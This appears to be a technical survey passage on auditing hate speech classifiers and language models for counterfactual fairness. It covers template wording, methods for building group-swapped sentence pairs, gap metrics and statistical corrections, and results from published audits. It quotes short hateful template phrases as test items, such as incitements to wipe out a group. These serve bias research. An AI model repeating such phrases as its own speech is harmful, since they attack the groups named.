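Rewording a template can substantially change how biased a classifier appears, even when the meaning stays similar. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) rewrote five templates from a toxicity test into 43 variants with similar meanings. For example, "[name] is a [adjective] [group]" became "[name] can be described as a [adjective] [group]". They measured how far the classifier's error rate for each group term was from its overall error rate, then added up these distances. With the same classifier and the new wordings, the total for false positives fell by 25%, from 7.69 to 5.78,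 and the total for false negatives rose by 127%, from 1.22 to 2.77.

About 72,000 of the 75,700 original test sentences came from a single template, so the totals mostly reflected one phrasing. It is safer to write many wordings of each idea and average the results calculated for each template, so that no single wording dominates.

Prompt wording still affects current models, though not always their measured bias. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked GPT-6 Luna to rate places on matters such as how intelligent their inhabitants are. Rewording the request revealed no bias that the original wording had hidden, but in one setting, reversing the rating scale raised the model's refusal rate on intelligence questions from 10% to 61%. Testers who prompt a language model to classify text should expect similar effects and record refusals separately.

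Templates are also short and express one idea each, whereas people on real websites quote each other, make jokes and change the subject. Using real posts instead solves this, but the tester no longer controls what else in the sentence depends on the group. Garg and colleagues give the example of a harmless comment that mentions "black power", which the swap turns into "white power", a white supremacist slogan. Their rule of concentrating on harmless comments doesn't exclude this case, because only the altered version is hateful.

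Researchers who use real posts therefore filter them heavily. Garg and colleagues measured the gaps only on comments of at most ten words, since a short comment is more likely to make sense after a swap. Fryer and colleagues accepted comments of 10 to 45 words but excluded toxic ones, since many were toxic only because of a slur. Templates are thus usually better for testing attacks, and real posts are most useful for finding false positives.

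### Making the swap

The simplest method is word replacement, in which a program looks up each group term and substitutes another. It needs few resources, is repeatable, and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. But it ignores context. Dorner and colleagues found that it had turned "white house" into "black house" and made a comment describe Barack Obama as white. The word "straight" would cause similar trouble in "a straight answer".

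Careful rules prevent some of these errors. For *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that swaps terms for sex and race in chatbot answers. It skips quotations, web addresses and fixed phrases such as "White House", "Black Friday" and "white wine". It makes all the replacements in one pass, so "men and women" becomes "women and men". It uses the neighbouring words to choose between "him" and "his" when replacing "her". Running the program twice restores the original text, and this is a useful test for any swapping program.

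The program cannot change names or indirect clues to a person's group. It also changes every term on its list, including those that refer to someone else. For example, it turns "His advice to his son" into "Her advice to her daughter", although only the parent's sex was supposed to change. Demir and colleagues considered using a language model, which could handle such cases. They kept the rule-based program because their training procedure needed a swap for every answer, which would have made a language model expensive, and because a language model might introduce unintended demographic changes.

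Indirect clues are common in real posts. One comment in Fryer and colleagues' data argues that headscarves are a cultural choice, since some Muslim women don't wear them. Replacing "Muslim" with "Jewish" would leave the headscarves in place and muddle the argument. LaMDA changed the headscarves to yarmulkes and the Muslim woman to a Jewish man. The new comment is coherent, but it differs from the original in sex as well as religion, so either could cause a difference in score.

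Dorner and colleagues tried two alternatives to word replacement. The first was style transfer, a technique for rewriting text in a different style, where "style" here means the group that a comment mentions. It works in four steps:

1. A classifier learns to recognise which groups a comment mentions.
2. A second model learns to restore comments from which some words are missing, given the name of a group.
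3. To alter a comment, the program blanks out the words that most strongly indicate the original group, one at a time, until the classifier's confidence that the comment mentions that group drops below 25%.
4. The second model fills the blanks with text about the new group.

Style transfer needs no list of terms and can find clues that nobody thought to list, but it can also change the meaning badly. In one comment objecting to the old claim that the United States is a "Christian nation", it changed the phrase to "white racist nation".

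The other alternative was GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. Dorner and colleagues asked it to rewrite a comment to be about a different group, gave a similar instruction in its editing mode, or had it fix the grammar and logic of a comment after word replacement. GPT-3 sometimes discarded the original text altogether, as when it reduced a long insult aimed at a Hindu nationalist to "A White person."

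Current models write far better than GPT-3 did, and researchers now give them more of the work of building pairs. Demir and colleagues had the model Kimi K2.5 build pairs from real requests to chatbots. The model finds the person a request is about and replaces any mention of that person's race or sex. If there is no such mention, it adds a short one. The two versions differ only in that phrase and in the grammar it requires. Adding a term would also work for hate speech tests, because it lets the tester use harmless posts that name no group.

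In *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025) instead generate prompts around known stereotypes. They report detecting up to 60% more unfair behaviour in chatbots than an earlier method that altered prompts in simpler ways. This approach is harder to apply to hate speech classifiers because someone would have to carefully label by hand each pair built on a stereotype, like the one about Jews and Norwegians controlling the banks.

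### Checking the pairs

Fryer and colleagues asked raters whether each altered comment was fluent, whether it still referred to the original group, whether it deserved the same label as the original, and how close it was to the original in meaning on a scale from 0 to 4. They accepted a comment if it passed the first three checks and scored at least 2 on the last. For comments about Islam, they accepted 84.5% of the word substitutions, 62.3% of LaMDA's versions, 33.0% of the deletions and 10.5% of the versions from Polyjuice, an older rewriting program.

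Substitution's lead over LaMDA did not hold for other topics. In a smaller comparison, three of the researchers served as raters. They accepted half of the substitutions for comments about Judaism or sexual orientation and 35% for comments about transgender people, and LaMDA did about as well.

Dorner and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge sentence pairs, mainly on whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment but not the other. The researchers selected 720 pairs, 240 from each method, and divided them equally among swaps between men and women, Christians and Muslims, and Black and white people. The originals came from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million internet comments. Nine American crowdworkers judged each pair after passing a test on ten easier ones.

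Respondents judged different treatment unfair in 85.9% of answers for word replacement, 85.2% for style transfer and 83.2% for GPT-3. When Dorner and colleagues counted majority votes instead of individual answers, the shares of pairs judged to deserve equal treatment were 97.5%, 96.2% and 93.7%. Majority voting makes agreement look almost complete, although about one in seven individual answers differed.

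Word replacement preserved the comment's content best, but it was the most likely to make one comment less accurate than the other, as with the "black house" and the white Obama. The two comments were rated equally factual in only 73.0% of answers, compared with 78.5% for GPT-3.

These 720 pairs were a favourable sample because every swap stayed within sex, religion or race. Dorner and colleagues also drew 500 pairs at random from their full pool, which included swaps across categories, and had five people judge each one. The majority called for equal treatment in only 78.8% of these pairs. The swaps across categories probably account for much of the drop. A tester who used the pool unchecked would count some correct verdicts as failures, because about one pair in five shouldn't get equal labels.

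Paying people to read every pair is expensive, so Dorner and colleagues trained a filter on 5,490 pairs that crowdworkers had judged. Its best balanced accuracy was 66.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good pairs the filter kept (86.8%) and the share of bad pairs it caught (46.6%). Applied to the 500 random pairs, the filter would discard roughly 50 bad pairs and 50 good ones. This would reduce the share of bad pairs from 21% to about 14%, so the filter would help but could not replace human reading.

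The human judgements were part of the problem, because one opinion is clearly not enough for a difficult pair. Dorner and colleagues went back to 500 pairs that one worker had marked as deserving equal treatment and that the filter was especially unsure about. They had two more workers judge each pair, and the majority overturned the original answer in 47% of cases.

Demir and colleagues also used a current model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to check the pairs. It reviewed each pair for naturalness and sorted it under a written policy that the researchers had developed with experts. Of 2,582 pairs, 1,737 should receive the same answer, 379 need different answers, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers, and 466 could be handled either way. About a third of the pairs were therefore not straightforward matches, even though the sentences were well written. The proportions would differ for hate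 speech, but the three classes are useful there too, because the reviewer needs a class for pairs on which reasonable rulebooks differ.

Simpler automatic checks need adapting before use on group swaps. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) describes two checks for altered test sentences in general. The first uses a language model to check that the original and altered sentences imply each other. The second measures how much less probable the altered sentence is than the original, as a sign of bad grammar or unnatural phrasing. But "My neighbour is Muslim" doesn't imply "My neighbour is Christian", so the tester would have to blank out the group terms before applying the first check. For the second, a fall in probability may only mean that people rarely write about the new group, in which case a strict limit would remove sentences about small minorities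 from the test.

### Using more than one kind of pair

Dorner and colleagues also examined whether a classifier that is consistent on one kind of pair is consistent on others. They trained several toxicity classifiers, each on a different kind of pair, and tested each one on every kind. They used counterfactual logit pairing (CLP), which penalises a classifier for scoring the two sentences of a pair differently. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that received the same verdict and each classifier's balanced accuracy at detecting toxicity.

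| Pairs used in training | Same verdict: 50-term swaps | Same verdict: longer-list swaps | Same verdict: style transfer | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 81.3% | 76.7% | 88.4% |
| 50-term swaps | 98.3% | 89.1% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| Longer-list swaps | 93.1% | 98.2% | 90.5% | 87.2% |
| Style transfer | 95.3% | 97.1% | 95.4% | 85.9% |

A developer who trained and tested a classifier on the 50-term swaps would report 98.3% consistency, but the same classifier gave different verdicts on about one style-transfer pair in seven. Blanking out the 50 terms widened the gap, with 99.8% consistency on swaps of those terms and 84.7% on style transfer. Training on style-transfer pairs generalized better to the other kinds of pairs but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

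Some style-transfer pairs are faulty, so a classifier may be right to treat their two sentences differently. To allow for this, Dorner and colleagues also tested classifiers on the pairs from their random sample that a majority had judged to deserve equal treatment. The differences shrank but did not disappear. Consistency was 82.1% without any training pairs, 92.8% after training on the 50-term swaps and 96.5% after training on a mixture of all three methods.

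Filtering the mixture before training raised consistency to 97.4%, an increase within the margin of error, and left accuracy unchanged. Most of the pairs were already sound, and the filter missed many of the bad ones. The filter seemed to improve accuracy when the researchers added 10,000 mismatched pairs, each joining a toxic comment to an unrelated harmless one. Balanced accuracy was then 79.3% with the filter and 71.1% without it, although the figure without it varied widely between runs.

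Making the classifier more consistent on the pairs also affected how evenly it treated groups in ordinary comments. After training on the mixture, the average gap between groups in the share of harmless comments correctly left alone fell from 20.9 to 6.1 percentage points, but the average gap in the share of toxic comments caught rose from 5.8 to 15.7 points. Filtering the pairs made both changes smaller, leaving gaps of 10.0 and 11.1 points.

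An auditor should find out which terms and method the developer used to build the training pairs, build at least some test pairs with different terms and a different method, and report the results for each kind separately. Garg and colleagues similarly kept 12 of their 47 single-word terms out of training and used them only for testing. If the developer won't disclose the training pairs, the auditor can write new templates and include less common group terms, which the developer is less likely to have used.

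## Measuring the difference between paired verdicts

The tester runs the classifier on both sentences of each pair, then summarises the hundreds or thousands of differences. The usual summary is the CTF gap, which Garg and colleagues defined for a single sentence and for a whole dataset.

### The CTF gap

For one sentence *x*, the gap is the average absolute difference between its score and the scores of its altered versions:

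$$\text{gap}(x) = \frac{1}{|\Phi(x)|}\sum_{x' \in \Phi(x)} |f(x) - f(x')|$$

As in the definition of counterfactual fairness, *f*(*x*) is the score and Φ(*x*) is the set of altered versions; |Φ(*x*)| is the number of versions in that set. A dataset's gap is the average of gap(*x*) over all sentences with at least one altered version.

For example, Garg and colleagues published scores for "Some people are …" of 0.98 for "gay", 0.46 for "Muslim", 0.28 for "Jewish", 0.04 for "Christian" and 0.02 for "straight". The "gay" sentence differs from the other four by 0.52, 0.70, 0.94 and 0.96, so its gap is the mean of these differences, 0.78. The gaps for the others are 0.39 for "Muslim", 0.345 for "Jewish", 0.405 for "Christian" and 0.42 for "straight". A dataset of these five sentences has a gap of 0.468, the mean of the five gaps.

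With real posts, the gap also depends on which version people wrote. With the same classifier and the same five scores, the gap would be 0.345 if the dataset contained only "Some people are Jewish" and 0.78 if it contained only "Some people are gay". A template has no original version, so *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021) averages the difference over all pairs of groups instead. The five sentences form ten pairs, and their average difference is again 0.468.

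### Why published gaps are hard to compare

Czarnowska and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found 26 fairness measures, 22 of them variants of three general formulas. The variants can give very different numbers for the same classifier, as the table shows for the five scores above.

| What the tester computes | Result |
|---|---|
| Average difference in score, all ten pairs | 0.468 |
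| Sum of the same ten differences | 4.68 |
| Average difference in score, the three pairs of religions only | 0.28 |
| Highest score minus lowest score | 0.96 |
| Average difference in logit, all ten pairs | 3.72 |
| Pairs with different verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 | 4 of 10 |
| Pairs with different verdicts at a threshold of 0.4 | 6 of 10 |

A sum grows with the size of the test set. A second template with the same scores would double it to 9.36 and leave the average at 0.468. A published formula doesn't always show which of the two a reported number is. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2021) defines CTF as a sum of logit differences and reports values of 2.22 and 1.99 for one classifier on two test sets. These values are probably average differences in logit, because they are far too small for sums over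 thousands of sentences and an average difference in probability can't exceed 1.

Bauer and colleagues also write CTF as a sum, but of differences between predicted labels, and they report values between 0 and 1. If the labels are 0 and 1, the average difference is the share of pairs with different verdicts. Their overall figure of 0.24 for an existing Dutch classifier is therefore not comparable with the 2.22 above or with the gap of 0.140 that Garg and colleagues report for harmless comments.

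The average gap also depends on which pairs are included. Restricting the example to religions lowers it from 0.468 to 0.28, because that removes the "gay" sentence. Researchers may have good reasons to leave out some swaps, such as the asymmetric counterfactuals, but the resulting average doesn't measure how the classifier treats those swaps.

#### Verdicts

The verdict-change rate is the share of pairs whose two sentences receive different verdicts. The five sentences in the example form 10 pairs. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags only the "gay" sentence, so 4 pairs differ. At 0.4 it also flags the "Muslim" sentence, and 6 pairs differ. At 0.01 it would flag all five, and the rate would be zero even though the scores are unchanged.

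Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, replaced pronouns in online comments with the names of controversial people. Among the comments that the classifier flags in at least one version, their "label distance" is the share that it flags in only one. Averaged over the names, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.40, depending on the threshold. If a classifier flags 20 of 1,000 comments before a swap and 20 after it, and 15 are the same, it has flagged 25 comments at least once and changed its verdict on 10 of them. The label distance is then 0.40, while the ordinary verdict-change rate, which counts all 1,000 comments, is 1%.

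#### Probabilities and logits

The logit of a probability *p* is ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). It is 0 when *p* is 0.5 and grows ever faster as *p* approaches 1, so the same change in probability changes the logit more near 1 than near 0.5. Moving from 0.50 to 0.54 changes the logit by 0.16, while moving from 0.95 to 0.99 changes it by 1.65, about ten times as much.

The five scores show the same effect near 0. "Jewish" and "Muslim" differ by 0.18 in probability, and "straight" and "Christian" by only 0.02. In logits, the two differences are almost equal, at 0.78 and 0.71.

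Probabilities are better for judging the effect on users, since a website applies its threshold to them. The difference between 0.999 and 0.9999 is 2.3 in logits, but no plausible threshold lies between the two scores. Logits are useful for diagnosis because they can show a dependence on the group term that is hard to see in probabilities near 0 or 1. They are less practical for language models that output their confidence as text, because a written score of exactly 1 has no finite logit. Garg and colleagues measure the gap in probabilities and penalise differences in logits during training.

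#### Toxic and harmless sentences

Prabhakaran and colleagues found that when they swapped the name in a sentence, the size of the change in its toxicity score had a correlation of −0.48 with the original score, meaning that sentences that already scored high tended to change less. A test set with many obviously toxic sentences may therefore show a small gap even if the classifier reacts strongly to group terms in milder sentences.

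The figures from Bauer and colleagues fit this pattern. The Dutch classifier's gap was 0.11 on toxic templates and 0.36 on harmless ones, so the pooled average of 0.24 is not close to either. In the tests by Garg and colleagues, the gap on templates was also smaller for toxic sentences (0.061) than for harmless ones (0.180). On real comments, the gap was larger for toxic comments (0.241) than for harmless ones (0.140). Asymmetric counterfactuals probably explain part of this reversal, since real toxic comments include them and the templates exclude them by design. The gap of 0.241 therefore includes some differences that are justified.

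### Consistency without correctness

Garg and colleagues also tested a model that replaces group terms with a single placeholder before scoring a sentence. It gave "Some people are gay" and the versions with "straight", "Jewish" and "Muslim" the same score, 0.61. Its gap over these four sentences is zero, compared with 0.51 for the original classifier. But at a threshold of 0.5 it flags all four harmless sentences, while the original classifier flags only one.

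"Christian" was not among the terms the model hid, and that sentence scored 0.16. Over all five sentences, the gap fell from 0.468 to 0.18, while the number of false positives rose from one to four. The verdict-change rate did not change, because one flagged sentence and four unflagged ones form four mixed pairs, as do four flagged sentences and one unflagged one.

Raising the threshold to 0.7 would reverse the ranking, because the model with hidden terms would flag none of the five sentences and the original classifier would still flag the sentence with "gay". Neither the gap nor the verdict-change rate measures correctness, so the tester has to report error rates at the threshold the website uses.

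### Which group loses

The CTF gap has no sign, so it doesn't show which groups the classifier scores higher. If the classifier had given 0.02 to "gay" and 0.98 to "straight", the gap would still be 0.468. An unsigned gap for each group doesn't solve this problem either. In the example, "Muslim" and "Christian" have nearly equal gaps, 0.39 and 0.405, although the classifier treats them very differently.

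Subtracting the average of the other four scores from each score keeps the sign of the difference. The results are +0.78 for "gay", +0.13 for "Muslim", −0.095 for "Jewish", −0.395 for "Christian" and −0.42 for "straight". Of the 15 measures that Czarnowska and colleagues could apply to more than two groups, only two kept the sign. More recently, *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) defined unfairness as the largest signed difference between any two groups.

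Averaging over all pairs can obscure a large gap that affects only one group, which is another reason to report each group separately. Suppose a list has 50 terms, and a classifier gives "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and the other 49 versions 0.02. Only 49 of the 1,225 pairs differ, so the average gap is only 0.038, even though the sentence about gay people scores 0.96 higher than every other version.

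Even a signed difference in score needs interpretation, because a higher score hurts a group on harmless sentences and protects it on attacks. Excess error, the measure that Wang and Song use in their 2026 audit, deals with this by counting errors separately for hateful and harmless templates:

$$\text{excess error of } g = r_g - \frac{\sum_{h \neq g} r_h}{k-1}$$

- *r*<sub>g</sub> is the share of templates that the classifier gets wrong for *g*, the group under examination.
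- *r*<sub>h</sub> is the same share for each of the other groups in turn.
- *k* is the number of groups, all tested on the same templates.

Suppose "All [group] are troublemakers" counts as hateful for all seven groups in a test, and the classifier misses only the version about women. On this template, the excess error for women is 1 − 0 = 1, or 100 percentage points. For each of the other six groups, it is 0 − 1/6, or about −17 points. If the classifier also missed the version about immigrants, the excess error would be 1 − 1/6, or about 83 points, for both women and immigrants, and 0 − 2/6, or about −33 points, for each of the other five groups.

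The seven values always add up to zero, so negative values are easy to misread. In the first case, Muslims have an excess error of −17 points only because women fare badly, not because the classifier protects Muslims better than gay people or immigrants. A classifier that missed all seven versions would have an excess error of zero for every group. The raw error rates therefore have to appear beside the excess errors.

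### Setting the tolerance

The result can depend on the tolerance ε. In the example, nine of the ten pairs fail at ε = 0.1 and six fail at ε = 0.3. Parziale and colleagues have testers fix the limit before they run the test, because no value is valid everywhere. They note that fairness researchers commonly accept deviations of up to 0.1, but their own limit applies to the similarity in meaning between two chatbot answers, so there is no particular reason to use the same number for toxicity scores.

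A tolerance is easier to defend if it is based on the consequences of the errors it allows. Suppose a site receives 10,000 attacks on women a month and the templates resemble them. If the false negative rate for women is one percentage point above the average for the other groups, the classifier will miss about 100 more of these attacks a month than it would at the average rate. Someone has to decide how many extra misses are acceptable. For scores, the tester can count the posts close enough to the threshold that a difference of ε would change their verdict.

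The tester also needs to know how much the results vary when the group stays the same. A conventional classifier normally returns the same score for a sentence every time, but a language model may not. Running the same sentences twice is one way to measure this variation. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test and cites a 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which the same version gave different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

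Random variation inflates the average absolute gap because positive and negative differences can't cancel. If a model's score for a sentence varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.05, two runs will differ by about 0.056 on average, even with the group unchanged. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports a similar effect for chatbots that answered surveys as imagined people. Its measure of the effect of swapping gender, role or education would have averaged about 0.09, on its own scale, even if the swaps had no effect. Averaging each sentence's score over several runs reduces this inflation.

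A stricter test compares the effect of changing the group with the effect of rewording the sentence. In *Compared to What?* (2026), changing a patient's gender in 919 medical cases changed a language model's answer about 15% of the time, but so did paraphrasing the case. The paper also repeated an earlier study of race, gender and pain treatment, and found that four of the five significant demographic effects had a matching effect in the baseline. For a hate speech classifier, a tester can compare the scores for "Some people are gay" and "There are people who are gay". If such rewordings move the score as much as changing the group does, the classifier is unstable, but the test has not shown that it reacts to the group in particular.

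Testing more templates is a better response to this instability than raising the tolerance, which could let a very erratic classifier pass because it is erratic. With more templates, random effects of wording tend to cancel out in a signed average, while a consistent disadvantage for one group remains.

### Uncertainty and the number of templates

Bauer and colleagues combined 34 templates with 85 group terms to make 2,890 test sentences. Treating these as independent observations would greatly overstate the certainty of the result, because the 85 versions of each template share almost all their words. A classifier that misjudges one version is likely to misjudge many of the others. Adding more group terms would do little to show how the result would change with different templates.

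In the four language tasks that Seshadri and colleagues examined, rewording the templates changed the measured bias by anywhere from −81% to +162%.

Survey statisticians use a correction called the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) gives as 1 + ρ(*n* − 1). Here *n* is the number of sentences per template, and ρ is the correlation between results for sentences from the same template. If ρ were only 0.1, the design effect for 85 terms would be 1 + 0.1 × 84 = 9.4, and the 2,890 sentences would carry as much information as about 307 independent ones. If ρ were 0.5, they would carry as much as about 67. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found the same problem in reading tests with many questions about the same passage. On one such test, the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

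Resampling whole templates, a form of the bootstrap, takes account of this without an estimate of ρ:

1. Draw as many templates as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the group versions of each template drawn, and calculate the gap or the excess error from them.
3. Repeat this many times. Wang and Song used 2,000 repetitions.
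4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

Some templates are hard for every group, and comparing the versions of each template with one another also removes that shared difficulty. If errors for two groups vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference between them is half what it would be with separate templates for each group.

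If the tester has written several wordings of each idea, the ideas are the units to resample. Kaplan resamples questions, each of which has six paraphrases.

The bootstrap works poorly with few templates. *GYROval* cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for a related method, but Bauer and colleagues had only 17 toxic and 17 harmless templates. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also argues against standard confidence intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

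Resampling can understate uncertainty when errors are rare, even in larger tests. If a classifier makes no errors in the test, every resample also contains none, and the interval runs from zero to zero. Wang and Song report such an interval for one model's excess false positives on women, measured on 96 harmless templates. But a classifier with a true error rate of 3% would make no errors on 96 independent templates about one time in twenty.

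The tester should then compare the interval with the tolerance rather than with zero. With a tolerance of 3 percentage points, a group whose excess error has an interval from 4 to 9 points fails. An interval from 0.5 to 2.5 passes, even though the difference is statistically significant. An interval from −1 to 5 is inconclusive, and counting it as a pass would reward the tester for using too few templates. Czarnowska and colleagues found a small but statistically significant effect for nationality, which had the least effect of the seven attributes they tested in sentiment classifiers.

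### False alarms across many groups

At the usual 5% significance level, each comparison has a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference. Seven groups and two kinds of error make 14 comparisons. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 51%. Comparing each pair of 85 group terms makes 3,570 comparisons, and about 179 would look significant by chance.

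Two standard corrections work from p-values. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the classifier treats the groups alike. Suppose the p-values for seven groups are 0.001, 0.010, 0.020, 0.040, 0.200, 0.500 and 0.800. Without a correction, the differences for the first four groups count as significant.

The Holm method limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 7, the next with 0.05 ÷ 6 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Here it stops at 0.010, leaving one significant group. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. It finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most *k* × 0.05 ÷ 7, and flags the *k* groups with the smallest p-values (*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, 2026).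 Here it flags three groups.

Holm is stricter and misses more real differences, so Benjamini–Hochberg is better for a first screening, after which someone will examine the flagged groups with new templates. Holm is safer for a public accusation that a classifier disadvantages a particular group. It also remains valid when the comparisons depend on one another, whereas the guarantee in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* assumes separate groups with independent p-values. Excess errors violate that assumption because the groups share templates and each group's value includes the errors of all the others.

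These corrections also do not by themselves test whether a difference exceeds the tolerance. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests each group against a stated tolerance and then applies Benjamini–Hochberg to the results. Any correction has to cover every comparison made, including those left out of the published report. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, therefore corrects across all pairs of models by default.

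## What tests of moderation systems and language models have found

Published audits of hate speech classifiers differ in whether they give every group the same sentences, and some contradict each other for this reason.

### Seven groups in the same templates

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote *HateCheck*, a set of test sentences that later auditors have reused. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations, most of which monitor online hate. They then listed 59 things a classifier should be able to do, and kept the 29 for which they could write short English sentences with a clear label. Eighteen of the 29 tests contain hate in different forms, such as threats, slurs and misspelled insults. The other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as "I love immigrants" (a counterpart to "I hate immigrants") and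 sentences that quote an attack to condemn it.

Most of the sentences come from templates that the team filled with the names of seven groups. Five trained annotators labelled each of the 3,901 sentences. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the team removed the sentence and all others from the same template, so that no group lost more sentences than another. This left 3,728 sentences.

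Röttger and colleagues tested four classifiers in December 2020 and January 2021. Two were versions of BERT, Google's open language model, each of which the team trained on a different collection of labelled tweets. The other two were commercial services, Perspective API and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on the 421 templates that exist for all seven groups.

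| Group named | BERT, first tweet collection | BERT, second tweet collection | Perspective API | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9 | 52.3 | 80.5 | 23.0 |
| Trans people | 69.1 | 69.4 | 80.8 | 26.4 |
| Gay people | 73.9 | 74.3 | 80.8 | 25.9 |
| Black people | 69.8 | 72.2 | 80.5 | 26.6 |
| Disabled people | 71.0 | 37.1 | 79.8 | 23.0 |
| Muslims | 72.2 | 73.6 | 79.6 | 27.6 |
| Immigrants | 70.5 | 58.9 | 80.5 | 25.9 |

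These percentages combine missed hate with harmless sentences wrongly flagged, since 325 of the templates are hateful and 96 are harmless. Even so, the first BERT classifier must have missed far more attacks on women than on any other group. It judged 147 of the 421 sentences about women correctly. Even if all 147 were hateful, it would have missed 55% of the attacks on women. For each of the other groups it made at most 130 errors in total, so it missed at most 40% of the attacks.

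The second BERT classifier had the same architecture as the first, but its worst results were for disabled people. This suggests that the difference came from the training tweets.

The two commercial services treated the seven groups almost equally, but neither was accurate. SiftNinja caught 9% of the hateful sentences in HateCheck. Perspective API caught 89.5% but also flagged more than half of the harmless ones, including 96% of sentences such as "No [group] deserves to die". A classifier that wrongly flags such sentences for every group still passes the same-structure test. Since HateCheck's templates name no majority religion, the results don't show whether Perspective API would flag "No Christian deserves to die".

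### Differences between systems and differences between groups

In their 2025 audit, Fasching and Lelkes tested seven systems on sentences about 125 groups. Each hateful sentence begins with "all" or "some", names a group and adds a hateful phrase such as "are a plague on society". Most then add an incitement, such as "and they need to be wiped out". Every group appears in the same 7,668 hateful sentences, for a total of 958,500. About 380,000 more sentences are positive or neutral. The groups include majorities, such as Christians and straight people, and groups that hate speech rules seldom protect, such as college students and "woke people".

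The main finding is that the systems score identical sentences very differently. The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. The range was 0.627 to 0.999 for sentences about Asians and 0.810 to 1 for sentences with the most severe anti-Black slur. Lelkes says in the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* that some communities are therefore "left far more vulnerable to online hate than others".

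These ranges compare systems with one another, whereas counterfactual fairness concerns how one system treats different groups. A strict system and a lenient one can disagree about every sentence even if each treats all groups the same. For six of the systems, the published averages allow a comparison between Christians and "woke people" within the same system.

| System | Christians | "Woke people" | Difference |
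|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.814 | 0.417 | 0.397 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 | 0.104 |
| Perspective API | 0.588 | 0.508 | 0.080 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 | 0.065 |
| Mistral moderation service | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.027 |

Changing the group affected the results of OpenAI's service most and Mistral's least. But if a rulebook protects religion and not political outlook, the same sentence should get different labels when it is about a religious group and when it is about a political one, so Mistral's consistency is a fault under that rulebook. Fasching and Lelkes included unprotected groups to see whether systems apply the same principles to everyone, but their audit has no human labels, so it can't show which differences are justified. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, they are now comparing the systems'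 results with people's judgements.

The averages for whole categories are also hard to interpret. Hateful sentences scored 0.822 on average for sexual orientation, 0.769 for gender and 0.557 for education. But five of the eight sexual orientation terms and six of the nine gender terms are slurs, while the education terms are mostly neutral phrases such as "graduate students". Some of the gap between categories therefore probably reflects the contempt in the slurs.

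The audit also showed that a prompted language model can give sentences about two groups the same score but different verdicts. For each language model and group, Fasching and Lelkes estimated the score at which the yes-or-no label switched. For Mistral Large, this was about 0.4 for Christians and 0.5 for Asians, so the model would usually flag a sentence scoring 0.45 if it was about Christians but not if it was about Asians. The dedicated moderation services seemed to apply one threshold to every group, about 0.63 for Mistral's service and 0.40 for OpenAI's. An auditor who compares only a language model's scores can miss this inconsistency.

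On positive sentences without slurs, most systems gave average scores below 0.02, but Mistral's moderation service and Perspective API averaged about 0.1. Mistral's service gave praise of Ku Klux Klan members more than 0.99, while OpenAI's gave it 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes count such high scores as false positives, but many moderators would want to remove "All KKK members are great people".

### How much commercial services rely on group terms

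For their 2025 audit, Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to Perspective API and to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI between March and August 2024. They used two methods to measure how much the services relied on group terms.

In the first test, the team swapped group terms, pairing 34 neutral terms for marginalised groups with terms for the corresponding dominant groups. This gave 25,738 sentence pairs from templates and 9,190 from HateXplain, a collection of labelled posts written by people. They subtracted the score for the marginalised group from the score for the dominant group, so a negative result means the sentence about the marginalised group scored higher.

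The results were negative for LGBTQIA+ people on every service and in every sample. The average was −0.24 for "gay" but −0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+", so a test that used only the broader label could have missed most of the problem. Amazon's service had the largest gaps for Muslims and Jews, but these gaps disappeared on hateful sentences. OpenAI's service had the smallest gaps overall.

When scores for Latinx people differed from those for white people, however, they were usually lower. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few attacks on Latinx people. It probably contained too many on gay people, Muslims and Jews. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences containing the neutral terms for marginalised groups were hateful. Dixon and colleagues found a similar imbalance in Jigsaw's training comments.

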